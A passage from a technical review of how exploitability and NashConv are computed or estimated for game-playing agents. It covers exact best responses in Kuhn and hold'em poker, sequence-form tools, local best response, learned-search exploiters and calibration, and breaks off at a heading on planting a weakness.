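| King, pass | Jack 1/12, queen 2/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Jack, bet | King 2/12 | −2/12 | −4/12 | −2/12 |
| Queen, bet | Jack 1/12, king 2/12 | −3/12 | −2/12 | −2/12 |
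| King, bet | Jack 1/12 | −1/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |

The best values add up to 2/12, which is player 2's best-response payoff.

The program then freezes player 2's policy and does the same for player 1, who may have to act twice. If player 1 holds the queen and passes, player 2 passes with the jack and bets with the king. The program first settles the later decision, whether player 1 should call that bet. Since player 2 bets only with the king, folding (−2/12) beats calling (−4/12). Adding the 2/12 that player 1 wins against the jack gives passing a value of 0. Betting is worse because player 2 folds with the jack and calls with the king, for a value of 2/12 − 4/12 = −2/12.

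| Player 1's card | Value of passing | Value of betting | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −4/12 | −5/12 | −4/12 |
| Queen | 0 | −2/12 | 0 |
| King | 4/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Player 1's best response earns 1/12. The game is zero-sum, so NashConv is 2/12 + 1/12 = 0.25 and exploitability is 0.125. In games that aren't zero-sum, the program also needs each player's current payoff. It can compute this with the same walk by averaging over the player's actions at each decision instead of taking the best one.

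Kuhn poker can be used to check the program because the game's value is known to be −1/18 for player 1. Against any frozen policy, player 1's best response must earn at least −1/18 and player 2's at least 1/18. If either computed value is lower, the program has failed to find the best response.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is letting the best response use hidden information. If player 2 could see player 1's card, it would call with the queen against the jack and fold against the king. Its value in that row would rise from −2/12 to 0, and its total payoff would double to 4/12.

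This mistake is easy to make in games with simultaneous moves, because a program usually has to put the moves in some order. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents using a learned model of the game, avoids it by keeping the first player's action out of the second player's information state. In rock-paper-scissors, a program without this safeguard would compute a best response for player 2 that wins every round, even against the equilibrium policy.

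The program can produce the same inflated value even when it defines the information states correctly. At each information state, it must add up an action's values over all the states the player cannot tell apart before it picks the best action. If it picks the best action in each state separately and then adds up the values, the player in effect sees the hidden cards. Running the program on a known equilibrium exposes both errors, because NashConv should be zero there. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 bluffs with a third of its jacks, always bets its kings and calls with two thirds of its queens. Either error would add 1/6 to this equilibrium's NashConv through player 2's best response alone.

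With a population, a different mistake is to average the policies' outputs directly. Suppose player 1 draws one of two policies before each game, with equal probability. Both play the jack and king as in the example. With the queen, the first policy always passes and then folds to a bet. The second always bets, so it never faces a bet after passing, but its network still outputs an action for that situation, say calling. Only the first policy ever passes with the queen, so the population always folds to a bet there, and player 2 should always bluff with the jack. Averaging the two outputs would instead have the population call half the time, which understates player 2's best-response payoff by 1/12. With other policies, the average can overstate it.

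The correct average weights each policy by how often it gets to the situation:

probability of action a in information state s = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σₖ wₖ rₖ(s).

Here wₖ is the probability of drawing policy k, and rₖ(s) is the product of that policy's own action probabilities on the way to s. The probabilities of chance events and opponents' actions cancel because they are the same for every policy in the population.

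For a neural network, the program must first build a table of the network's probabilities for each legal action at every information state. *NashDreamer* then computes best responses in the true game rather than in the agent's learned model, because a best response computed in the model might exploit the model's errors or miss weaknesses that the model leaves out.

### Scaling up to limit hold'em

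The tree walk is about as efficient as a method that visits every state can be, but some games have too many states. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the rules fix the size of each bet. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states at 9.17 × 10¹⁷, which would take ten years to visit at three billion per second. (Bowling and colleagues later gave a lower count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷.) Four changes cut the calculation time to about a day.

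The main change was to walk through the *public tree*, which branches only on events that both players can see. In Kuhn poker, player 1's bet leads to the same public situation whichever card player 2 holds. Player 1 cannot see that card, so its probability of betting with each of its own cards doesn't depend on it. The ordinary method looks up these probabilities again for each card player 2 might hold. On the public tree, the program looks them up once and calculates the values for all of player 2's cards together. In hold'em, up to 1,326 hands can share one lookup. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. The gain depends on how slow the lookups are, and they can be slow for poker policies that take up many gigabytes on disk.

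The second change sped up the calculations at the end of the game. Once all five shared cards are on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every possible pair takes over a million comparisons. Because only the order of the hands matters, the program can instead sort them by strength and keep running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker or stronger. Two players cannot hold the same card, so the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the player's cards. This subtracts the hand containing both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. This method gives exactly the same answer 7.7 times faster.

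Third, many deals differ only in their suits. Evaluating one deal from each group of equivalent deals, and weighting it by the group's size, made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the policy plays equivalent hands identically, which a neural network may not do unless its designers build in the symmetry.

Different branches of the public tree can run on different processors. Johanson and colleagues split the game at the point where the first shared cards appear, which gave 24,570 pieces that each took about four and a half minutes to process. One processor would have needed 76 days to do them all, but 72 processors finished in just over a day.

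The method gave exploitabilities of 135 to 422 milliblinds per game for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For comparison, a player who always folds is exploitable for 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Most of these differences had not shown up in match results. Three programs lost between 1 and 7 milliblinds per game to the competition's top-ranked program, which was exploitable for 300, but their own exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 237. PULPO won the event for earning the most from the other entrants despite an exploitability of 399. The method also showed that some programs became more exploitable in the full game while still improving in the simplified version they trained on.

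In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used the accelerated calculation to check their own solution to limit hold'em. They had run CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, for 68.5 days on 200 machines, or 900 years of work for a single processor core. The resulting policy had an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per game. If the 76 processor-days from 2011 are a fair guide, checking a policy took thousands of times less computation than finding this one.

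The target, set in advance, was 1 milliblind per game, based on how much luck there is in a lifetime of poker. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5,000 milliblinds. A perfect opponent with an average edge of 1 milliblind per game could therefore play 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years and still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

The two best-response payoffs also showed that perfect play earns the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds per game. The lower bound is what the dealer's policy earns against a best response, and the upper bound is what a best response earns as dealer against the non-dealer's policy. The difference, about 2 milliblinds per game, is the NashConv.

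### The sequence form

Poker suits the public tree because all the bets are public. In games where the moves are hidden, an onlooker sees very little, so less of the computation can be shared. To compute exact values for several such games, Rudolph and colleagues' software package, exp-a-spiel, uses a representation called the *sequence form*.

The sequence form describes a policy by listing, for each action in each information state, the product of the player's own action probabilities up to and including that action. For player 1's queen in the worked example, this product is 1 for passing and 1/2 for passing and then calling. Averaging these lists also gives the correct average policy for a population, because the products already account for how often each policy reaches each information state.

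If x and y are the two players' lists, and the matrix A contains player 1's payoffs multiplied by the chance probabilities, then player 1's expected payoff is xᵀAy. The program calculates Ay, which gives the value of each of player 1's action sequences against y, and −Aᵀx, which gives the value of each of player 2's action sequences against x. It then works back from each player's last decisions and keeps the best action at each information state. This is the same calculation as in the poker example, in matrix form.

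The sequence form is about a thousand times smaller than the game tree, and exp-a-spiel saves further memory by generating the entries of A as needed instead of storing them. The table gives the time for a best-response calculation on a 24-core machine with 256 GB of memory. OpenSpiel's own routine ran out of memory on all five games.

| Game | Information states (millions) | States (billions) | Seconds with exp-a-spiel |
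|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.24 | 11 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 19.9 | 27 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 27.1 | 27 |
| 3×3 dark Hex | 6.1 | 19.1 | 47 |
| Abrupt 3×3 dark Hex | 27.3 | 29.3 | 47 |

In the phantom and dark games, players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose another one, but in the abrupt versions the player loses the turn instead. The largest game that OpenSpiel could finish was liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player, which took it 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel 0.45 seconds.

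Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum of the two gains, but the formula in their appendix omits the division by two, so a reimplementation that follows it will produce values twice as large. Their reported values do not exceed 1, the highest possible average in the board games, so they appear to have used the halved version.

### Comparing learning algorithms by exact exploitability

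Earlier papers mostly measured exploitability in Leduc poker, which has 936 information states, or played agents against one another in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues object that an agent in Leduc poker can visit the same few situations repeatedly until it plays them precisely, while an agent in a large game must play well in many situations it has never seen.

They compared seven algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD are generic *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned more. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO (which builds a population of best responses), ESCHER (based on counterfactual regret minimisation) and R-NaD, a more specialised policy-gradient method. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the five best settings for each pair with ten new seeds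 each, adding 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a setting can do best in the first round by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

The three generic methods did best overall and were about equally good. Fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did badly in most games. Its median exploitability in the first round was at least 0.98 in all four board games, where 1 is the worst possible score. Training each best response for longer made the results worse, presumably because the fixed budget then allowed fewer best responses.

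The *entropy coefficient*, the weight of a training bonus for random behaviour, provides the push towards randomness that the generic methods needed. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. These low defaults may explain why generic methods did poorly in earlier comparisons.

The comparison may still have favoured the generic methods. Rudolph and colleagues centred the settings for these methods on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier research had found to work well in such games. They centred many of the settings for fictitious self-play on values from an example for Leduc poker. They do not claim to have proved their hypothesis, and they acknowledge that better settings for the other algorithms may lie outside the range they searched. They also tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, although dozens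 exist, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

The choice of games also limits the result. In 3×3 dark Hex, player 1 can win whatever player 2 does, so exploitability measures only the flaws in player 1's policy. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) also objects that these games require little exploration, and offers a benchmark of longer games where rewards are harder to find.

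The generic methods can still be improved. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to PPO's estimate of an action's value, which varies with later random choices. An agent learning alone becomes less random over time, but one near equilibrium often has to keep randomising, so the noise persists. Averaging over the later choices lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned policy-gradient methods. Farina also worked on the study by Rudolph and colleagues, so this is not an independent test of that study's conclusions.

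The conventional solvers in exp-a-spiel store a separate entry for every information state. On the four board games, they reached exploitabilities of 0.0006 or lower within 512 iterations, so solving these games doesn't require deep learning. The games are useful for testing learning methods intended for games too large for a conventional solver.

### Where exact computation ends

When the policy is a neural network, the number of information states is often the first obstacle. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ of them even after removing symmetries. At a million queries per second, filling in the policy table would take about 160 days, before the program could start computing the best response.

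*NashPG* (2025), which proposes another policy-gradient method, computes exact values with OpenSpiel for Kuhn and Leduc poker and with exp-a-spiel for the abrupt board games. For anything larger, it trains an exploiter instead. Fan and Farina likewise report exact values only for mid-sized games. For no-limit hold'em and Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game with three players, they rely on matches against other programs.

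Having more players does not in itself make a best response harder to define. When the opponents' policies are fixed, they become part of the environment, and the remaining player only has to maximise its own payoff. The reach probability is the chance probability multiplied by the action probabilities of all the opponents. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the average gain for any number of players by traversing the full game tree. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does the same using linear programming on the sequence form. Ganzfried addresses the difficulty of finding an equilibrium in games with three or more players, which is a separate problem from checking a given set of policies.

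Adding players requires more computation, because each player needs its own best response and the game tree grows. In three-player hold'em, the program would have to track more than a million possible pairs of opponents' hands in each public situation, compared with at most 1,326 single hands in the two-player game.

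## Estimating the value in games too large to solve

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers instead build or train an *exploiter*, an agent meant to beat a frozen policy. This is much easier than the original training because the frozen players stay fixed, like the physics in the pole-balancing task. Any single-agent learning method can therefore train an exploiter, and a flat reward curve again suggests that the method has stopped finding improvements.

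### Why an exploiter gives a lower bound

Let π′ᵢ be the policy of an exploiter that takes player i's place while the others keep their frozen policies π₋ᵢ. Its gain is

gᵢ = uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π).

The first term cannot exceed bᵢ(π₋ᵢ), the most any policy can earn against the others, so gᵢ is at most the true deviation gain δᵢ for any exploiter. Adding the gains over all players gives a lower bound on NashConv, and averaging them gives a lower bound on exploitability, called the *estimated exploitability*. If an exploiter does worse than the policy it replaces, its gain is negative and the bound for that player is zero, since a true deviation gain is never negative.

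In the Kuhn poker example, player 2's best response earned 2/12 and player 1's earned 1/12, for a NashConv of 0.25. Suppose an exploiter in player 2's seat learned the best response except that it folded the queen to a bet instead of calling. It would earn 1/12, and the estimated NashConv would be about 0.17.

A high estimate is strong evidence that a policy is exploitable, apart from sampling error, because the exploiter has achieved that gain against it. A low estimate may mean either that the policy is hard to exploit or that the exploiter is weak, so an agent with a lower estimate than another may still be the more exploitable of the two.

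An exploiter can be a set of hand-written rules, an existing program or a human expert instead of a trained agent. Each plays a legal policy, so any of them that beats the frozen agent on average establishes a lower bound on its exploitability.

The bound holds only if the exploiter follows the rules of the game. It may know the other players' policies, since the definition of a best response takes them as given. It can therefore read a network's weights or ask for the probability of each action in any situation. But, like an exact best response, it may not see the other players' hidden cards or the random numbers that will determine their next actions. If it could see them, the supposed lower bound could be far above the true value.

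### Local best response in no-limit poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips instead of a fixed amount. The two-player version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the exact method, while the limit game has about 10¹⁴. Researchers therefore judged no-limit programs by playing them against one another until Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced an exploiter called *local best response* (LBR) in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*.

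LBR tracks how likely the opponent is to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. At the start, every hand that doesn't contain one of LBR's own cards is equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, LBR looks up how often the frozen policy would take that action with each hand. It multiplies each hand's probability by that frequency, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities because LBR has access to the policy.

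When it is LBR's turn, it looks one action ahead. It assumes that the opponent may fold immediately, but that otherwise nobody will bet again and the players will compare hands once all the shared cards are on the table. Let P be the number of chips in the pot, c the number LBR must add to stay in, and W its probability of winning the comparison, averaged over all the shared cards that could still appear. Folding is worth 0, because the chips already in the pot are gone either way. Calling is worth

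U(call) = W × P − (1 − W) × c.

To evaluate a raise of r chips on top of the call, LBR looks up how often the frozen policy would fold each hand. Let F be the total probability of a fold, and let W′ be LBR's probability of winning against the hands that stay in. Then

U(raise) = F × P + (1 − F) × [W′ × (P + r) − (1 − W′) × (c + r)].

LBR repeats this for each bet size on its list and takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value.

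For example, suppose all the shared cards are on the table and the pot holds 4 chips. The frozen policy is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats LBR's, or a weak one, which loses to it. It bets 2 chips with every strong hand and half of its weak hands. After the bet, LBR calculates the probability of a strong hand as (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The pot now holds 6 chips, so calling is worth 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 2 ≈ 0.67 chips.

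LBR also considers raising by 6. Suppose the frozen policy responds by folding all its weak hands and half of its strong ones. It then folds with probability 2/3, and when it stays in, LBR always loses. The raise is worth 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 8 ≈ 1.33 chips, twice as much as calling, so LBR bluffs. The bluff is profitable because the frozen policy folds too many strong hands.

The bound holds even though the assumption that nobody will bet again is often false. LBR uses the assumption only to choose its actions. Lisý and Bowling then play a large number of real hands, in which the opponent bets and raises as it normally would, and average LBR's winnings. Poor predictions lower these winnings by leading to poor choices, but they cannot raise them above what a best response would earn.

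Some poker programs randomize how they interpret a bet of an unfamiliar size, so their exact action probabilities may not be available. Lisý and Bowling estimate them by querying the program several times and averaging the answers. They use a new, independent query to choose the action the program takes, because reusing an earlier query would give LBR advance information about that action.

LBR queries the strategy for every possible private hand at every bet size it considers, so evaluating n bet sizes can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary match, or about 74,000 times as much with 56 bet sizes. The factor is only about n + 1 for programs that work out the rest of a hand for all private cards at once. On the cluster that Lisý and Bowling used, 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. The hands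 are independent, so they can be split across many machines.

### Close matches and large losses

The three best programs in the 2016 competition were closely matched, with every match between them decided by less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. They did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its policy to save disk space.

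The table shows how much LBR won, in milliblinds per hand. In the last two rows, LBR only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
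| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

A program that always folded would have lost 750. Every program in the table lost more than four times that to the strongest version of LBR it faced, even after allowing for sampling error. These losses are lower bounds on exploitability, so a better exploiter could only have made the programs look worse. As with the limit programs, this weakness had not shown up in the match results, and the programs ranked differently on the two measures. For example, Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to LBR.

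The second row of the table shows that an exploiter's winnings can greatly understate the true value. Against both Alberta programs, LBR won less with 56 bet sizes in all four rounds than when it could only fold or call. Extra options cannot hurt a true best response, which can ignore them, but they can hurt LBR because it is greedy. It bets heavily before the later cards have shown whether it is ahead, or makes the opponent fold while the pot is still small. Forcing it to wait until the third round to bet increased its winnings against Hyperborean 2013 from 619 to 5,062. Testing only the unrestricted version would therefore have underestimated that program's exploitability by a factor of at least eight.

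Varying the exploiter's options also helped to locate the programs' weaknesses. Each program solved a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, then mapped real situations onto it. The simplified games almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the losses in the third row cannot come from unfamiliar bets. Lisý and Bowling attribute them mainly to the grouping of hands.

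Another program treated every hand separately, but its training game allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. When local best response (LBR) used only those bets, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand, although a true best response limited to the same bets would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. The program was close to equilibrium in its training game but easy to exploit in the full game. An exploiter limited to the bets the program normally makes would have missed this.

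### Learning the search

LBR works in poker because there are only 1,326 possible private hands to track and because the chance of winning if nobody bets again is a reasonable guide to a hand's value. Few other games offer such a simple guide. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) replaces it with a learned one, in an algorithm called ISMCTS-BR. The algorithm combines a *value network*, which estimates how much the exploiter will earn from a given position, with a tree search that can query the frozen policy.

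Before each of its moves, the exploiter simulates many possible continuations of the game. Each simulation has up to four parts:

1. If the game has hidden information, the program draws the hidden part at random, using the probabilities implied by what the opponent has done so far. This is the same Bayesian reasoning that LBR uses.
2. On the opponent's turns, the program draws an action from the frozen policy.
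3. On the exploiter's turns, it chooses an action that has done well in earlier simulations or that they have seldom tried.
4. When it reaches a position that no earlier simulation has reached, it stops and uses the value network to estimate the exploiter's final payoff.

The exploiter then plays the action that came out best. After the game, the program trains the value network on the result, which makes the estimates in later searches more accurate.

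AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a similar search but models its opponent as choosing moves as carefully as it does. An exploiter's search uses the moves the frozen policy will actually make, so it can choose a move that a good opponent would punish if the frozen policy won't. The exploiter's value network likewise learns to estimate a position's value against that policy, which may be very different from its value under perfect play.

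In chess, the algorithm found no exploit against the later training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style agent. *Approximate Exploitability* attributes this to a missing learning signal. An exploiter that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so training has nothing to reinforce. The estimate of zero is still a valid lower bound, but it carries almost no information. An exploiter that first learns to beat an early checkpoint and then moves on to stronger ones might do better. A conventional chess engine could also be used without any training, and would establish a gain if it beat the frozen agent.

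The search was more successful in Go, where it found a way to exploit the scoring at the end of the game without outplaying the agent in the usual sense. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the player with the higher score for stones and territory wins. An agent can therefore play well throughout and still lose if it misjudges how the rules will score the final position. Self-play may rarely correct this error, because both copies of the agent misjudge the position in the same way. Researchers have since found ways to beat much stronger Go programs.

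The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With 800 simulations per move, for example, a game in which the exploiter made 100 moves would need 80,000 simulations, each of which queries the frozen policy whenever it is the opponent's turn. Training the value network takes many such games. Because the network learns about one particular opponent, measuring ten checkpoints takes ten training runs, or at least ten rounds of further training. The method therefore suits a final agent better than regular checks during training.

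### Exploiters trained by ordinary reinforcement learning

An approach that needs less computation is to train an exploiter without search, by letting it play against the frozen policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) used this approach for Solly, an agent that plays a small version of Liar's Poker. Each of three players receives three secret digits between 1 and 3. In turn, they bid on how often a digit appears among all nine, such as "four 2s", or challenge the last bid. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may raise the bid once or let it stand. The bidder wins one unit from each of the other players if the final bid is correct, and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

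Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. Each seat needs its own exploiter because the order of bidding gives the players different information. Training them separately also makes each exploiter's task simpler than Solly's, since Solly had to learn all three seats while its opponents kept changing. The exploiters used DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, with a network of three layers of 64 units each. Each exploiter trained for a million steps. Every 5,000 steps, it played 1,000 test rounds without the random exploratory actions it used for learning. The reported score is an average over the last ten tests.

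The three players' payoffs in a round always add up to zero, so three copies of Solly average zero across the seats. The exploiters' average reward across the seats therefore equals the estimated exploitability. It was about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly that had trained for 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. A player who won every round as the bidder would earn 2 units per round. The exploiters' rewards were similar in all three seats.

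Solly clearly became harder for this kind of exploiter to beat, but 0.25, which Dewey and colleagues call a lower bound, may be well below the true exploitability. They found no higher score when they tried a network with layers four times as large, which suggests that network size was not the limitation. Too little training, poor exploration or a weakness of DQN itself could still have limited the exploiters. Each exploiter trained for only a million steps, whereas Solly learned from billions of hands.

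Even a modest exploiter can reveal more than strong human opponents. In the two-player version, expert players who had competed on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s won an average of 4 units per 100 hands against Solly, with a standard error of 10, so there was no clear sign that they could beat it. The exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Part of the difference is that the humans played 100 hands and the exploiter played 1,000, but the exploiter had also trained only against Solly.

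A low exploitability score from a single learning algorithm may reflect a flaw in that algorithm. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, therefore trained three exploiters and kept the highest result. Their method plans the actions of up to 10,000 similar agents from recorded data. They tested it in three environments: a grid where agents gain by matching their neighbours, a task where everyone's contributions must add up to a target, and a battle between two armies. In the first two environments, they measured exploitability by replacing one agent with an exploiter and keeping the trained policy for all the others. In the battle, the exploiter replaced a whole team, so the result is the team's gain rather than an individual's.

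Two of the exploiters used policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO. The third looked only one step ahead and always took the action with the highest estimated value, using a learned estimate. Each trained for 50,000 episodes. Li and colleagues then averaged each exploiter's payoffs over 1,000 episodes and used the highest of the three averages.

They describe the result as a tight lower bound. The PPO and one-step exploiters each found at least 94% of what the REINFORCE exploiter found, and the last 50 rounds of training changed the results by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the estimate doesn't depend on a lucky run or on stopping too early, but weaker evidence that it is close to the true value, because three exploiters that learn from similar episodes can all miss the same profitable deviation. If a deviation required a long sequence of unrewarding actions, the one-step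 exploiter could easily miss it and the other two might never find it.

The estimated exploitability of their method fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of agents, as their theory predicts. The same procedure gave slowly rising values for six of the ten methods compared, so the exploiters could still find gains in larger populations. This suggests that the fall was not simply caused by weaker exploiters.

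The size of the values is harder to interpret. With 10,000 agents, they were below 0.02 in the first two environments and below 0.05 in the battle. Li and colleagues divided each gain by the product of the maximum reward per step, the planning horizon and a factor for discounting future rewards. In the two environments with more than one step, that product is larger than any discounted total an agent could earn, so a value of 0.02 there could be much more than 2% of the largest possible total.

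### Few-shot exploitability in Diplomacy

An exploiter's success also depends on how much it knows about its target. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) compared exploiters with different amounts of knowledge in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. In this board game, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and carrying them out simultaneously. There are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders each turn, so even a best response for a single turn is impossible to compute.

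The exploiter uses an approximation called *sampled best response*. Each turn, it draws several candidate sets of orders for its own units from one policy, and several sets of orders for the other six players from the frozen policy. It tries every candidate against every set of opponents' orders, estimates the value of each resulting position with a network, and plays the candidate with the highest average. Using the same opponents' orders for every candidate prevents any candidate from facing easier opponents by chance. Like LBR, the exploiter looks only one turn ahead.

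Anthony and colleagues placed one exploiter among six copies of the frozen agent. Seven identical players would each average a seventh of the points, or about 14%. The strongest exploiters had a win rate of 48%, so the deviation gain was at least about 34 percentage points. These exploiters judged positions with the agent's own value network and drew half of their candidate moves from the agent's policy and half from a network that imitated human players.

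Anthony and colleagues also wanted to know how quickly someone unfamiliar with an agent could learn to exploit it, since people had beaten earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. For this *few-shot* measure, the exploiter drew all its candidates from the human-imitation network and used a value network from a separate training run. The only information it had about the target was a few sampled orders each turn.

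During training, few-shot exploitability fell, but the strongest exploit Anthony and colleagues could find stayed about the same. The agents became harder to exploit only for opponents with little information. If the researchers had used only the weaker exploiter, the falling curve would have looked like progress towards equilibrium. This is a reason for caution about curves like Solly's, where all the exploiters had the same small budget.

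Few-shot exploitability is still useful, because an agent that will meet each opponent only a few times may never face one with much experience against it. But for judging convergence, only the strongest exploiter matters, because NashConv depends on the best deviation that exists, however hard it is to find.

### A procedure for estimating exploitability

The following steps assume that no exact calculation is possible and that the game's rules are available as a simulator.

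1. *Freeze the policy.* Save everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including any search it does before acting and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Anthony and colleagues found their agents more exploitable at low temperatures, so an agent measured at one temperature and used at another may be weaker than the estimate suggests. Switch off any further learning. If the agent is a population, draw one member at the start of each game and don't tell the exploiter which one it is.

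2. *Decide what the exploiter may see.* Its actions can depend on its own information state and on anything about the frozen policies, but not on hidden information or on random draws that have yet to take effect. Access to action probabilities allows methods like LBR and ISMCTS-BR. Without it, the exploiter has to learn by playing. As with an exact calculation, test the exploiter against a known equilibrium in a small game. If it wins clearly more than the value of the game, it is seeing something it shouldn't.

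3. *Choose a starting point and a budget.* An exploiter that starts from random play may lose every game to a strong agent and learn nothing, as apparently happened in chess. Starting from a copy of the frozen policy avoids this, because the copy already does as well as the agent it replaces. Dewey and colleagues saw something similar when they showed language models Solly's recommended probabilities before each decision in the two-player game. Models that had lost to Solly without help improved, and some came out ahead. A copy may also inherit the frozen policy's blind spots, though, so at least one exploiter should start from something else. Set the same budget for all the agents in a comparison, and continue well past the point where the exploiter's reward first levels off.

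4. *Run several kinds of exploiter, with several random seeds for each.* Two algorithms that explore in different ways are more informative than many runs of one. Vary the restrictions on the exploiter too. Nobody would expect a ban on betting in the first two rounds to help a poker player, but it multiplied LBR's winnings against some programs. Do this separately for each seat, unless the game treats all the seats alike.

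5. *Select the best exploiter for each seat.* Use a set of test episodes that played no part in training. Taking the highest of several noisy scores favours the luckiest exploiter as well as the best one. If ten exploiters all had a true gain of zero and each measurement had a standard error of 0.03, the highest of the ten would average about 0.05. For an agent near equilibrium, that could be the entire estimate.

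6. *Measure the selected exploiter again on fresh episodes.* This removes the advantage of having been lucky in the selection. Li and colleagues do not say whether they used separate episodes for selecting and measuring their exploiters, so their smallest values may be slightly too high as lower bounds. Dewey and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by averaging an exploiter's last ten tests instead of picking the best. Subtract the frozen policy's own payoff in the same seat, replace a negative gain with zero, and add or average the gains over the seats. Report the result with the payoff range, the types of exploiter and the training each one received.

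## Checking how far an estimate falls below the true value

A low exploitability estimate may come from a strong policy or a weak exploiter, and repeating the measurement doesn't show which. In the chess experiment in *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploiter found no weaknesses in the later checkpoints, and repeat runs gave similar results. But the agent could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, above level 5, so it was probably far from perfect play.

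### Calibration where the answer is known

The most direct check is to run the exploiter in a game small enough for an exact calculation and see how much of the true value it finds. *Approximate Exploitability* does this for an agent trained on Leduc poker with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The agent's NashConv was 4.78, and the paper's learned search found 4.46, or 93%. For a similar agent in liar's dice, it found 97%. (The paper's text gives roughly 85% for Leduc poker, but in its table that figure belongs to an agent that plays at random.)

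The paper also compares the learned search with LBR on three hold'em policies simple enough that their exact values can be worked out by hand. The values are in big blinds per game, summed over the two seats.

| Frozen policy | True NashConv | Found by learned search | Found by LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

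The text describes this game as no-limit hold'em with four betting options, while the table's caption calls it limit hold'em.

LBR does well against the policy that always calls because that policy never bets, just as LBR assumes. Exploiting random play takes planning over several moves, and LBR looks only one ahead. The learned search can plan further but missed almost a third of what it could have won from the always-call policy. Neither method's percentage could have been predicted from the other's. Running both and keeping the higher result would have found at least 98.9% of the true value for each of the three policies.

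We can learn little about strong agents from these results. The A2C agent in Leduc poker had a NashConv of 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of random play. The exploiter missed 0.32 of this, or about 7%, but the same shortfall could be most of a good agent's NashConv. Nobody knows whether the exploiter would also miss 7% against a good agent, so dividing its estimate by 0.93 would not reliably correct it.

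A better calibration uses policies about as strong as the one being evaluated, in the largest games where exploitability can be calculated exactly. The exp-a-spiel package from Rudolph and colleagues makes this practical for games with millions of information states. For example, running the PPO exploiter from *NashPG* on the abrupt board games would show how far its estimate falls below the true exploitability in those games, but not how much the gap widens in larger ones.

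Calibration also shows how much slower an exploiter is than an exact calculation. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds, while the learned search took 150 seconds, five million times as long. When an exact calculation is possible, an exploiter is worth running only to test how well it works.

### Planting a weakness

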